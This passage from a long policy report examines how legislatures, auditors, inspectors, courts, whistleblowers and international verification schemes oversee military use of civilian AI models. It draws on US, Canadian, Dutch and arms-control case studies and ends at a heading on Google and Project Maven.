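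Under SB 53, an employee dismissed after making a report must show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. The EU directive also requires the employer to justify the dismissal. These rules help, but a case can take years, and someone who has lost a security clearance may be unable to work in the field in the meantime. The federal proposal would offer reinstatement and double back pay.

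None of these laws protects every form of dissent. In August 2025 Microsoft dismissed four employees who had protested its work with Israel, two of them after a sit-in at its president's office. Microsoft said they had seriously broken company policy. Protests can draw attention to a contract, but they are not reports to a regulator, and these protesters relied largely on information newspapers had already published.

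The most detailed accounts of military use have come from people who went to journalists, the riskiest way to disclose it. Sources described Unit 8200's recordings to journalists, who also obtained leaked papers about Microsoft's servers. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". Anthropic's contract would not have revealed that. But readers cannot question an anonymous source and must rely on the newspaper to have checked the claims. Leaks can also be forged, and OpenAI caught Russian operators forging them.

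### Which countries these sources miss

All these sources reveal more about some countries than others. The United States has a freedom-of-information law and courts that enforce it, newspapers that publish leaks, and AI companies whose employees argue with their managers in public, as Google's did over Project Maven. Reporters have also published the accounts of dissenting Israeli intelligence officers. Researchers studying China have thousands of procurement notices, but they have no comparable way to get a contract that the PLA withholds, and an employee who leaked one would take a far greater risk.

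Differences in discovery rates can reverse a comparison between countries. In a hypothetical case, one country has 40 covert programmes that use civilian AI and outsiders discover half, while another has 200 and outsiders discover 5%. The public would know of 20 programmes in the first country and 10 in the second, and might conclude that the more open country was the worse offender. Nobody knows the real discovery rates, so a count of known cases cannot rank countries by how much they hide.

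American documents describe contracts in detail and name the model's developer, while Chinese notices describe what a unit wanted to buy and often leave out the model. Russia's use of foreign open-weight models produces few records of either kind because a download needs no contract. The little that outsiders know about it comes mainly from think tanks and from companies such as Anthropic that caught individual users.

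Coverage is also uneven within a single country. Reporters pursue Anthropic and OpenAI because readers have heard of them, but they don't take the same interest in a small contractor that retrains a crop-survey model for an army. Anyone filing a freedom-of-information request has to describe the records they want, which is difficult if they have never heard of the contractor.

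## Legislatures, inspectors and courts with access to secret programmes

An inspector with a security clearance can read the unredacted file and question the people who wrote it, which someone who files a freedom-of-information request cannot do. Cleared people can examine a programme without disclosing its secrets to the public, because they either publish a summary that omits the sensitive details or report only to a committee or minister.

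If an inspector looked into the army intelligence unit that uploads tapped phone calls to a commercial translation service, they could read the contract, ask who had approved it and find out how long the company keeps the recordings. A public summary could state that a unit had sent intercepted calls to a private company without permission and had since stopped. It could withhold the names of the unit, the company and the language, so an opponent would learn little from it.

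### What American overseers may demand

| Body | What it may demand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Documents and testimony, by subpoena if the majority agrees | For the most closely held programmes, the Pentagon may brief only the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office | Records of federal agencies | It cannot sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence |
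| The Pentagon's inspector general | Department records and staff; documents and testimony from contractors, by subpoena | The defence secretary may halt an inquiry on national security grounds, but Congress must hear of it |
| Courts | Evidence relevant to a case | Someone must sue and show harm, and the government may claim that the evidence is a state secret |

The majority controls subpoenas. Most of the recent questions about military AI came from Democrats, who were in the minority and so could not compel answers.

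Senator Warren asked Hegseth ten questions in her letter of 6 July 2026 and gave him two weeks to reply. She asked for the text of the eight agreements for classified networks. She also asked whether the department uses AI at any stage of choosing targets, which tools it uses and how it checks their output. Other questions covered whether it uses AI to analyse bulk data on Americans, and how it compares companies' models before picking one for a task. She asked for unclassified answers as far as practicable. The department does not appear to have published a reply. Warren sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, so officials may have briefed her in private.

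In September, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for an investigation into two incidents involving military AI. They are the senior Democrats on the Senate's intelligence committee, armed services committee and defence spending subcommittee, so they have better access to secret programmes than most senators. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they wanted inspectors general to have unrestricted access when investigating. One incident was the strike in Minab, where a targeting platform had reportedly used outdated geographical data. The other was an operation that the military called off after intelligence from a special operations command reportedly included a falsehood generated by AI. The senators cited press reports for both, perhaps because they could not mention what else they knew, or because the department had told them nothing.

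A request can also fail because nobody kept the record. In October, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia asked for a closed-door briefing on how the White House preserves staff members' chatbot prompts and the replies. They cited press accounts that President Trump had asked Grok how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of Maduro, and they argue that such exchanges are presidential records (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). The National Archives requires federal agency staff to keep AI results that they rely on in a decision, but each agency judges when its staff have done so, and an analyst who regards a chatbot as a convenience may keep no record.

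### What GAO has counted

Most published figures on AI oversight at the Pentagon come from GAO. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), GAO found that the department's inventory of AI activities left out classified ones. GAO had delivered a sensitive version of the report in February 2022 and published a public version the next month that left out information the department considered sensitive. The Pentagon accepted all seven recommendations, and GAO had closed six by August 2026. The last, on which part of the department is responsible for what, was due for completion in April 2027.

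GAO's October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives a count of 378 AI "use cases" as of February. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, cite more than 800 unclassified projects in 2023. Use cases and projects are different units, so the lower number doesn't mean that the military halved its use of AI. GAO gives Maven as an example of a use case, although Maven now serves several military commands. The count therefore shows little about how much soldiers rely on AI, and nothing about whose models they use.

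Spending on military AI is also hard to measure. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) puts the total allocated to AI-driven programmes since 2016 at $75 billion or more, excluding secret programmes. Toh and Ayoub's longer report for the same institute describes $75 billion as the amount that forecasts suggest AI-related programmes could cost. One of its examples is an Army contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets, a programme that had cost about $1.5 billion by 2023. The total is therefore best read as a rough measure of planned rather than actual spending.

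The October report also describes the Pentagon's own checks. The office that promotes "Responsible AI", the department's name for safe and lawful use, had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). A council meant to coordinate this work across the armed forces did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that it still has no charter. Officials blamed other priorities.

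GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that in four cases respondents said no requirement for the system matched the department's Responsible AI principles, and in three they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor its output. Ten hand-picked cases cannot represent all 378, but GAO's questions revealed uncertainty about monitoring among people running the systems, which none of the contracts or procurement notices had shown.

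The principles have changed too. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy defines Responsible AI as using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. An official who applied that definition would treat a supplier's ban on mass surveillance as a defect. In August 2025 the Pentagon also moved its AI office down the hierarchy. The office's head used to report to the deputy secretary and now reports to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who led the dispute with Anthropic.

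In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting GAO's budget roughly in half, but Congress did not adopt the cut.

### The inspector general's classified reports

The Pentagon's inspector general has examined uses of AI closer to intelligence work. In June 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General announced its *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), to find out what the department had done about its earlier recommendations. The announcement lists a 2023 evaluation of how defence intelligence agencies use "human language technology", which includes automatic transcription and translation. It also lists a February 2026 evaluation of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures.

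Both reports are classified. The first may well cover the kind of work that the invented intelligence unit gave to its translation service, but only the report's title and date are public. Defense Daily's *DoD and NSA Inspectors General to Evaluate NSA Use of AI/ML* describes another evaluation, this one of AI in the National Security Agency's interception work.

An inspector general can examine secret programmes only while the department's leaders tolerate it, and the post has become less secure. On 24 January 2025 more than a dozen inspectors general received an email dismissing them "due to changing priorities" (Garcia, 2025). The Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, was among them. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons before removing an inspector general, and Warren wrote that Congress had received neither. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled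 that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

Later that year Hegseth began overhauling the inspector general's office. Critics quoted by the House Oversight Democrats (2025) called the overhaul a coordinated assault on oversight. The Republican senator Chuck Grassley has also criticised the office. In June 2026 he wrote to Storch's successor about an old cloud-computing contract, accusing the office of telling the Senate Judiciary Committee, in effect, that the matter was none of its business (Grassley, 2026). The office is still examining AI, and announced its follow-up evaluation that same month.

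### The weapons testers

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. Its staff can learn what AI a weapon contains and how often it fails. The law requires an unclassified version of any classified annual report, so the office's annual reports were the closest thing the United States had to a regular public summary of weapons testing.

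GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) describes how Hegseth ordered the office in May 2025 to drop any work that the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff. In August 2026 Elizabeth Warren's Senate office (2026) published a letter from Warren and Representative Donald Norcross that set out GAO's findings. The testing office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and its oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173. Although the list was shorter, some of the remaining staff had to cover more programmes, or ones outside their expertise. They also lost access to a central store of test data for about two months and had trouble finding secure rooms for classified work.

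The list also leaves out most programmes that use a faster purchasing route. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110. GAO heard concerns that the armed services might be choosing fast routes partly to avoid testing. Testers could easily miss a commercial model that was added to a weapon through one of these routes.

By the end of July the office had removed its annual reports from its public website. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) gives an official's explanation that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into a detailed profile of American weaknesses. The concern is reasonable for future reports, because anyone with a language model can now search decades of test results in an afternoon. But some of the removed reports had been public for years, and any serious adversary will have kept copies.

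### Reporting duties in the defence acts

Congress sets most of its reporting requirements through the annual National Defense Authorization Act. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The fiscal year 2025 act requires the Pentagon to report periodically, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Since 2025 the Pentagon has also had to report any waiver of the directive, including the weapon concerned, the reason for the waiver and its duration.

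These reports go to committees and may be secret. They still improve on what came before. Toh and Ayoub note that in 2019 the department said no weapon had ever needed the directive's senior review, and that in 2023 it declined to say whether this was still true. However, the reporting duties do not cover a language model that ranks targets for an officer to approve, because the directive applies to weapons and the model would be providing advice.

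A reporting duty tied to a directive can also shrink if officials rewrite the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that President Trump ordered a revision by early September 2026. If the new text requires senior review for fewer weapons, the Pentagon will need fewer waivers and have fewer to report.

For other uses of AI, the main inventory rule came from President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, which required agencies to list "high-impact" uses, such as classifying someone as a terrorist. It did not require them to give the list to Congress. Agencies' AI chiefs could also waive the safeguards for a year at a time and renew the waivers without limit.

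A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more to report thefts of model weights within 72 hours and serious flaws within seven days (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The companies would also have to confirm every 90 days that their earlier filings were still accurate. The Pentagon could use these reports to oversee its suppliers, but because they would go to the Pentagon and concern the companies' conduct, they would do little to help others oversee the military.

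Requiring more reports may not help much. Congress required about 500 from the Pentagon in 2000 and more than 1,400 in 2020, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. Officials now use AI to draft some of the reports, and it is unclear how they check the drafts.

### Courts

A court can order the government to produce evidence that no senator has obtained, but only in a case someone has brought. Much of what the public knows about Claude's military version comes from the record of Anthropic's lawsuits. Anthropic could sue because it knew that the Pentagon had blacklisted it, but people selected for surveillance by an AI system usually do not know that they have been. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs, who included lawyers and journalists, could not show that the government would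 intercept their communications.

Judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approve surveillance programmes in secret and normally hear only the government's side. In 2011, Judge John Bates found that part of the National Security Agency's internet collection violated the Constitution because it collected tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. The agency had to change its procedures, and the government published a redacted version of the opinion in 2013. This is good evidence that secret oversight can change a programme. But the court had approved the collection for years based on a mistaken description, and learned of the mistake only when the government corrected it.

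### The Canadian and Dutch review bodies

Canada and the Netherlands have specialist bodies that review intelligence work full time. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), founded in 2019, can examine national security activity in any federal department, including the armed forces. It is entitled to see almost anything these departments hold, including legal advice but not cabinet confidences. It employs its own technology specialists, sends classified reports to ministers and publishes edited versions.

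One NSIRA review examined software that Canada's border agency used to pick out air passengers for closer checks. It found that the agency could not always justify the indicators it relied on, which created a risk of discrimination, and that it kept too few records of its choices for anyone to verify that they were lawful. NSIRA can only recommend changes. It has since begun a review of how Canada's security agencies use and govern AI.

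The Dutch committee, the CTIVD, oversees the civilian and military intelligence services. Its staff have direct access to the services' computer systems, so they don't have to rely on officials to select the files. They can also question witnesses under oath. The committee reports publicly to parliament and puts secret details in a classified annex.

In 2022 the CTIVD examined automated tools that the two services used to search online sources, including commercial products. It concluded that Dutch law did not provide adequate safeguards for such intrusive searches. That report was only advisory, but the committee's complaints department can issue binding decisions. In June 2022, after a complaint from the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, the department ordered the services to delete five large collections of data. A temporary law in force since July 2024 also lets the committee stop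 some cyber operations while they are under way, subject to appeal.

Canada's NSIRA can follow a programme from one department to another, which would help if an army lent a system to the border police. The Dutch CTIVD has a narrower remit but stronger powers within it. Either body would have a reasonable chance of finding an AI account that an intelligence unit used for translation. However, neither body's review concerned a general-purpose language model, and the CTIVD's authority covers the intelligence services, not an army's use of AI in combat.

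### What cleared overseers can still miss

Full access does not help an inspector who does not know what to look for. If the intelligence unit pays for its translation account from its office services budget, an inspector who asks for all AI contracts will not receive the invoice. This can happen even if the unit is hiding nothing, because its accountant may think of the service as translation rather than AI.

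AI labels are unreliable even in civilian inventories. OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* reports that GAO found the Department of Homeland Security did not confirm whether the uses it listed were really AI. Missing entries are harder for an auditor to catch than wrong ones, because there is nothing on the list to question. Searching payments for the names of AI companies would avoid relying on labels, but would miss any use of Claude that the military paid for through Palantir.

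Subcontractors are harder to inspect. NSIRA has a right to information that departments hold or control, but not to a private company's own files. In the United States, the inspector general can subpoena a contractor, but routine checks depend more on the contract. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI used a flexible form of contract that Toh and Ayoub describe as exempt from many oversight requirements. They also cite a 2022 review by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which found that contractors left out even basic details of how their algorithms worked and that the department was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". An inspector who relies on the department's files would lack the same information.

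In spring 2026 a group of senators asked AI companies whether they would have to notify Congress if the military used their products unlawfully, according to Capitol Releases. Such a duty would give Congress a second source of information, but a company that cannot see how its model is used on a classified network would have nothing to report.

Legislators who find a problem in a secret programme may not be allowed to disclose it. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, but he could not say what the interpretation was. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the bulk collection of phone records. Wyden knew about the problem and had a vote, but he could not use what he knew to persuade voters or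 most of his colleagues.

### What a public summary could contain

The military has good reasons to keep much of this confidential. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, notes that disclosing how a system works could show an enemy how to poison its data or interfere with it. She expects armed forces to audit their own systems but thinks outside audits are unlikely. She proposes "translucency", in which governments share enough about the most consequential uses to build confidence while keeping much else secret.

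The Brennan Center wants Congress to make the Pentagon explain how it uses AI, what it spends and which risks and failures it knows about. The risks and failures are the hardest to publish safely. If a report revealed that a targeting model mistakes snow-covered lorries for tanks, an enemy would use such lorries as decoys. A statement that inspectors had found four serious failures, and that the department had fixed three, would be of considerable use to a legislator deciding whether to fund the programme but would give an enemy little help.

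Small numbers can still reveal secret information, for instance if only one unit uses a particular kind of system. To reduce this risk, inspectors could combine figures from several programmes or wait a year before publishing them. The Pentagon's inspector general could start with its follow-up evaluation, publishing how many recommendations from the two classified reports remain open without describing them.

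## Verification between states

American, Canadian and Dutch inspectors examine their own governments under their own laws. A foreign government has no such right. It can spy or ask for access, which the other side can refuse.

If two rival states agreed to keep civilian AI out of their targeting systems, each would want to check that the other was complying. The most obvious way would be to inspect the military networks where a forbidden model would run, but both states would be very reluctant to allow that. Civilian data centres would be easier to inspect but less informative, because an army can download an open-weight model and run it somewhere else.

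### How much inspection an agreement can stand

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to inspections because inspectors who look for a forbidden weapon also see other things, such as how a base is guarded, and their government could use that knowledge in an attack. Agreement is rare even though arms races are expensive for both sides and a state could prove that it was not arming by letting its rival look.

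In their model, state A monitors state B. In each period B can secretly try to develop a weapon, at cost k and with probability λ of success. Inspectors detect an attempt with probability τ. Keeping the agreement saves the two states a total of S, and A can offer B up to that amount as a reward for complying. B complies if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than if A caught and punished it, and δ is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one. The right-hand side is B's expected gain from cheating. The left-hand side is the reward B can expect to lose, since A finds out if the weapon succeeds or if inspectors catch a failed attempt.

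If S = 100, G = 600, k = 10, λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, cheating has an expected profit of 54 − 10 = 44, and B's expected loss is 9 + 81τ. B will therefore cheat unless inspectors catch at least 43% of attempts.

Inspections must also not reveal so much that A would rather attack than keep the agreement. Suppose peace is worth 1,000 to the two states together, and B could get 314 by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. The agreement must offer B at least that much, which leaves at most 686 for A. If inspections that catch half of all attempts would let A gain 670 by attacking B, both states can still do better by keeping the agreement. If they would let A gain 700, no division of the 1,000 gives both states enough to keep it.

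Let τ<sub>min</sub> be the lowest detection rate that deters cheating, and τ<sub>max</sub> the highest that B can safely allow. When spying alone is not good enough, an agreement is possible only if

τ<sub>min</sub> ≤ τ<sub>max</sub>

If inspections exposed only cheating, there would be no upper limit, and the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting the weapon. If spying alone reaches τ<sub>min</sub>, they need no inspections. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspectors, because a battleship takes years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard.

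Negotiators can sometimes make inspections more acceptable by limiting what they reveal. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories on the same terms. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible after the Americans proposed narrower checks, including a sensor at one production plant that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles made there.

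In the model, inspectors may miss cheating but never accuse an innocent state, an assumption that suits missiles better than AI. Coe and Vaynman note that a few false alarms would change little, but many would make agreements harder to sustain, because a state might be punished even when it complied. A search for military users among a company's customers would produce mostly false alarms.

### Telling military and civilian versions apart

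Whether τ<sub>min</sub> is below τ<sub>max</sub> depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and inspectors need to look more closely when it is low. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and when it is high, a close look exposes more unrelated secrets.

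| | Few uses | Uses throughout the armed forces or economy |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since about 1970: good prospects for agreement | Warships: agreements that rely on spying or limited inspections |
| Military version hard to recognise | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology: almost no effective agreements |

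Nuclear power shows that verification depends both on whether civilian and military uses can be told apart from outside and on how much else an inspection reveals. The same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. Governments have accepted them because a visitor to an enrichment plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner of this table a "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. An inspector would need access to the inner workings of AI systems to tell military systems from civilian ones, and those systems will be connected to much else that a government wants to protect. Their evidence fits this forecast but is limited. They examined 24 technologies, only five of which fell into the dead zone, and they judged for themselves how distinguishable and integrated each was.

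Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union launched satellites and nuclear missiles with the same boosters from the same facilities. By the 1970s, the missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so American analysts could easily distinguish them. Military AI might diverge from civilian AI in a similar way, for example if armies came to rely on models trained only for them.

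*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies the two properties to general-purpose models. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, argues that governments will spread these models through their economies to become richer, which will also strengthen their armed forces. A rival will find it hard to tell whether a country that is buying chips and hiring engineers wants better hospitals or better weapons.

Hickey agrees that such models are highly integrated, but thinks their distinguishability depends on the stage examined. Hickey rates it very low for algorithms, low for training data in general, low to medium for computing power, medium for finished software and high for military hardware. Fine-tuning data reveals more than the general data used to train the original model, because developers choose it for a particular task. Hickey therefore sees more room for agreement than Vaynman and Volpe do, and suggests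 limiting particular weapons and sharing some test results.

This argument is useful because it avoids treating AI as a single technology. A swarm of armed drones is physical, so a satellite or spy might observe it, whatever model controls it. But the argument helps less with office work. Hickey expected military systems to use older and more rugged chips, which would give observers a clue, but an analyst who opens a commercial chatbot through the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal needs no special chip.

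### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that officially developed vaccines and medicines.

Biopreparat's cover was effective because it was partly true. Its institutes did make medical products, and they could use the same fermenters and sealed laboratories to make weapons. From outside, an institute that grew plague bacteria for a vaccine looked much like one that grew them for a warhead.

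Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union was developing biological weapons, especially after anthrax killed at least 66 people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Moscow falsely blamed contaminated meat, and foreigners could not easily disprove the claim. The accident also revealed little about the civilian institutes, because it happened at a military site.

The decisive information came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989. He described the Soviet biological weapons programme, so British and American experts knew what to ask about when they visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts gave civilian explanations for the equipment, but at one site a scientist mentioned work on smallpox, which senior managers then denied. Biopreparat's former deputy head, Ken Alibek, defected in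 1992 and confirmed much of Pasechnik's account.

In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to exchange further visits. Russian inspectors went to American pharmaceutical sites, including some of Pfizer's, and the industry worried about its trade secrets. Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories. Inspectors needed deep access because it was hard to tell whether equipment was for civilian or military use, but Russia and the United States both had things at those sites that they did not want to show.

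Military work would be even easier to conceal at a civilian AI institute than it was at Biopreparat, because adapting a language model for intelligence work requires a server and some documents, while Biopreparat needed fermenters, test animals and rooms built to contain plague.

### Iraq's missing growth medium

UN inspectors in Iraq had more success because they could count something. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and created a commission, UNSCOM, to check. Iraq admitted only to a small biological research programme and said its large plant at Al Hakam made animal feed.

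UNSCOM inspectors asked about growth medium, a nutrient mixture for growing bacteria. Hospitals use it to diagnose infections. The inspectors established that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes, most of it in 1988, although its hospitals needed no more than about 200 kilograms a year. Much of it had arrived in large drums, an odd choice for hospitals because the powder spoils after opening. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes of the medium.

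UNSCOM reported the discrepancy in April 1995. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for its weapons programme, but still denied putting them into weapons. It dropped that denial after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected in August. Coe and Vaynman attribute the discovery of most of the programme to his defection. That is fair for the bombs and warheads, but UNSCOM's accounting had already forced Iraq to admit production.

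The same method later misled people. Iraq never fully accounted for the growth medium, and before the 2003 invasion American officials cited the anthrax Iraq might have grown with it. But Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. A gap in the records could mean a hidden stockpile, poor bookkeeping or destruction without witnesses.

Iraq also had reason to obstruct inspectors even if it had no weapons to hide, because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Most of the blocked visits involved presidential palaces or the office that handled both weapons concealment and Saddam's personal security. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have helped the United States remove Saddam. American officials instead took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

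### Whether computing power can be counted

Growth medium was useful evidence because a weapons programme required tonnes of it and civilian uses required very little. Nuclear inspectors rely on a similar contrast. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how the IAEA tracks declared nuclear material between facilities and supports this accounting with inspections, cameras, satellite images and environmental samples.

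Advanced chips are the closest equivalent for AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares them with the other things a developer needs. Training data and algorithms take up almost no space, and electricity has too many other uses. But large collections of AI chips are specialised and bulky, so inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding and counting them.

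But the comparison with growth medium is imperfect. Bacteria consume growth medium, whereas a hospital and an army can use the same chip on the same day. Civilian demand for AI chips is also enormous, so a large purchase is not suspicious in the way that 39 tonnes of growth medium was.

The amounts also differ. In Iraq, the unexplained share was more than 40%, but a much smaller share of a data centre's computing would matter. The military adaptation would take an eight-chip server about an hour, which equals about three seconds of work for a data centre with 10,000 of the same chips. If inspectors accounted for 99.99% of the centre's computing over a year, the remaining 0.01% would be about 53 minutes, enough for roughly a thousand such jobs.

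Counting chips is more promising for finding a secret attempt to train a leading model from scratch. But an army that can adapt an existing civilian model has little need to train its own.

### Proposals for verifying AI agreements

For this reason, most recent proposals focus on large-scale training. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They divide verification into two tasks, much as the IAEA does. Inspectors would check that a state's declarations about its chip use are accurate and that it has no undeclared uses.

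They describe six ways of doing this, each intended to work even if the others fail:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that copy the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

Verification methods that rely on people could start fairly soon. Technical methods need substantial research, and a determined state could probably get around today's versions.

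The paper's list of rules that states might verify includes military limits, such as a restriction on using weapons data to train large models. But Baker and colleagues caution that small systems may often be enough for narrow military tasks. They think only the chip features and data-copying devices might verify small-scale use of a leading model. The power used by a small deployment could fall within a power sensor's margin of error, and so few people would be involved that perhaps none of them would disclose it.

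By one estimate, storing the prompts and answers from a large model would add around 0.01% or less to the cost of running it. If that is right, expense is a poor excuse for having no records, but confidentiality is a better one because the stored prompts could include classified intelligence.

Proposals from 2026 have a similar focus:

- *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines agreements that set a computing threshold and track the chips needed to exceed it. It leaves out consumer graphics cards.
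- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) would monitor the connection between a data centre's computers and the outside world. This would provide raw evidence of how the operator used them, which inspectors would still have to interpret.
- *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concerns limits on research into advanced AI.
- *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* is mainly about enforcing export controls, but suggests that the same checks could later support international agreements.

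*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, from 2025, explains why thresholds are so common. It uses the amount of computing in a model's initial training as a stand-in because nobody yet understands AI safety well enough to write a more direct rule. This stand-in may be acceptable for an agreement about dangerous abilities, but not for one about military use.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, come closest to asking whether an army is using civilian computing. They imagine AI chips in tamper-resistant cases, each with an extra processor that can report what the chip has done or block certain uses. Such a device might let one state show another that a particular drone needs human approval to attack. It might also stop civilian chips from training on certain dangerous biological data.

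They are much less hopeful about detecting military purpose in general. They write that a chip can hardly detect that it is controlling a drone, let alone "whether it is dropping packages or bombs". They suggest that intelligence agencies may be able to find the important military facilities anyway, so states may not need to check civilian chips. This seems plausible for drone factories, but not for an intelligence unit that sends phone calls to a commercial translation service, because the unit needs no special building.

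A narrower check, like the sensor at the missile plant, might be more acceptable. Inspectors running a provenance test on a targeting system, for example, would learn only whether its model was derived from a named civilian one. But the inspected army would choose which system to show them, and could install a different model after they left.

A neutral inspector could also help, since it could see everything and report only whether the state was complying. In principle this removes the conflict between transparency and security, but both states have to believe that the inspector is impartial and that neither has planted spies on its staff. UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected Iraq's weapons programs in the 1990s, did not meet these conditions.

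### Where the international talks stand

The most formal talks, on autonomous weapons, take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, Ziegler (2026) reports that a review conference in November 2026 could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

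Part of the dispute was over the word "negotiate". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word in the final report, and the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The Japanese-language report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be legally binding.

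Løvold says the planned instrument has no clear content, so it is too early to say whether it will require states to report on their weapons or admit inspectors. Like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, even a strong text would probably not cover an AI system that only recommends targets to an officer.

A separate UN process covers other military uses of AI, but it has focused on collecting opinions. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which asked the secretary-general to gather the views of governments, companies and others, and to list existing and proposed norms (Acheson, 2025, *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence*). A later resolution, 80/58, led to informal discussions in Geneva in June 2026.

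Governments have also met since 2023 at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for the June discussions, says that the summits' outcome documents and similar declarations contain only abstract language about responsibility. The organisation wants governments to disclose at once how AI contributes to their use of force, develop common practices for auditing and reporting, and stop basing targeting decisions on AI until safeguards are in place.

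Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments could regulate what states do with AI instead of which systems they possess. A rule against attacking hospitals, for instance, applies whatever software an army uses, and outsiders can often see when somebody has broken it. They acknowledge that such a rule allows a response only after the damage is done. Knowing that a rule was broken also reveals little about the AI. The public learned of the strike on the school in Minab, but not what part, if any, Claude played in it.

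## What exposure has changed, and the case for secrecy

Outsiders usually learn about military use of civilian AI after it has begun. Exposure can still restrain armies and companies if it makes them stop, or if fear of it deters them in future. Google is the longest-running test case, because reporters and Google employees have been exposing the company's military work since 2018.

### Google, from Project Maven to classified networks

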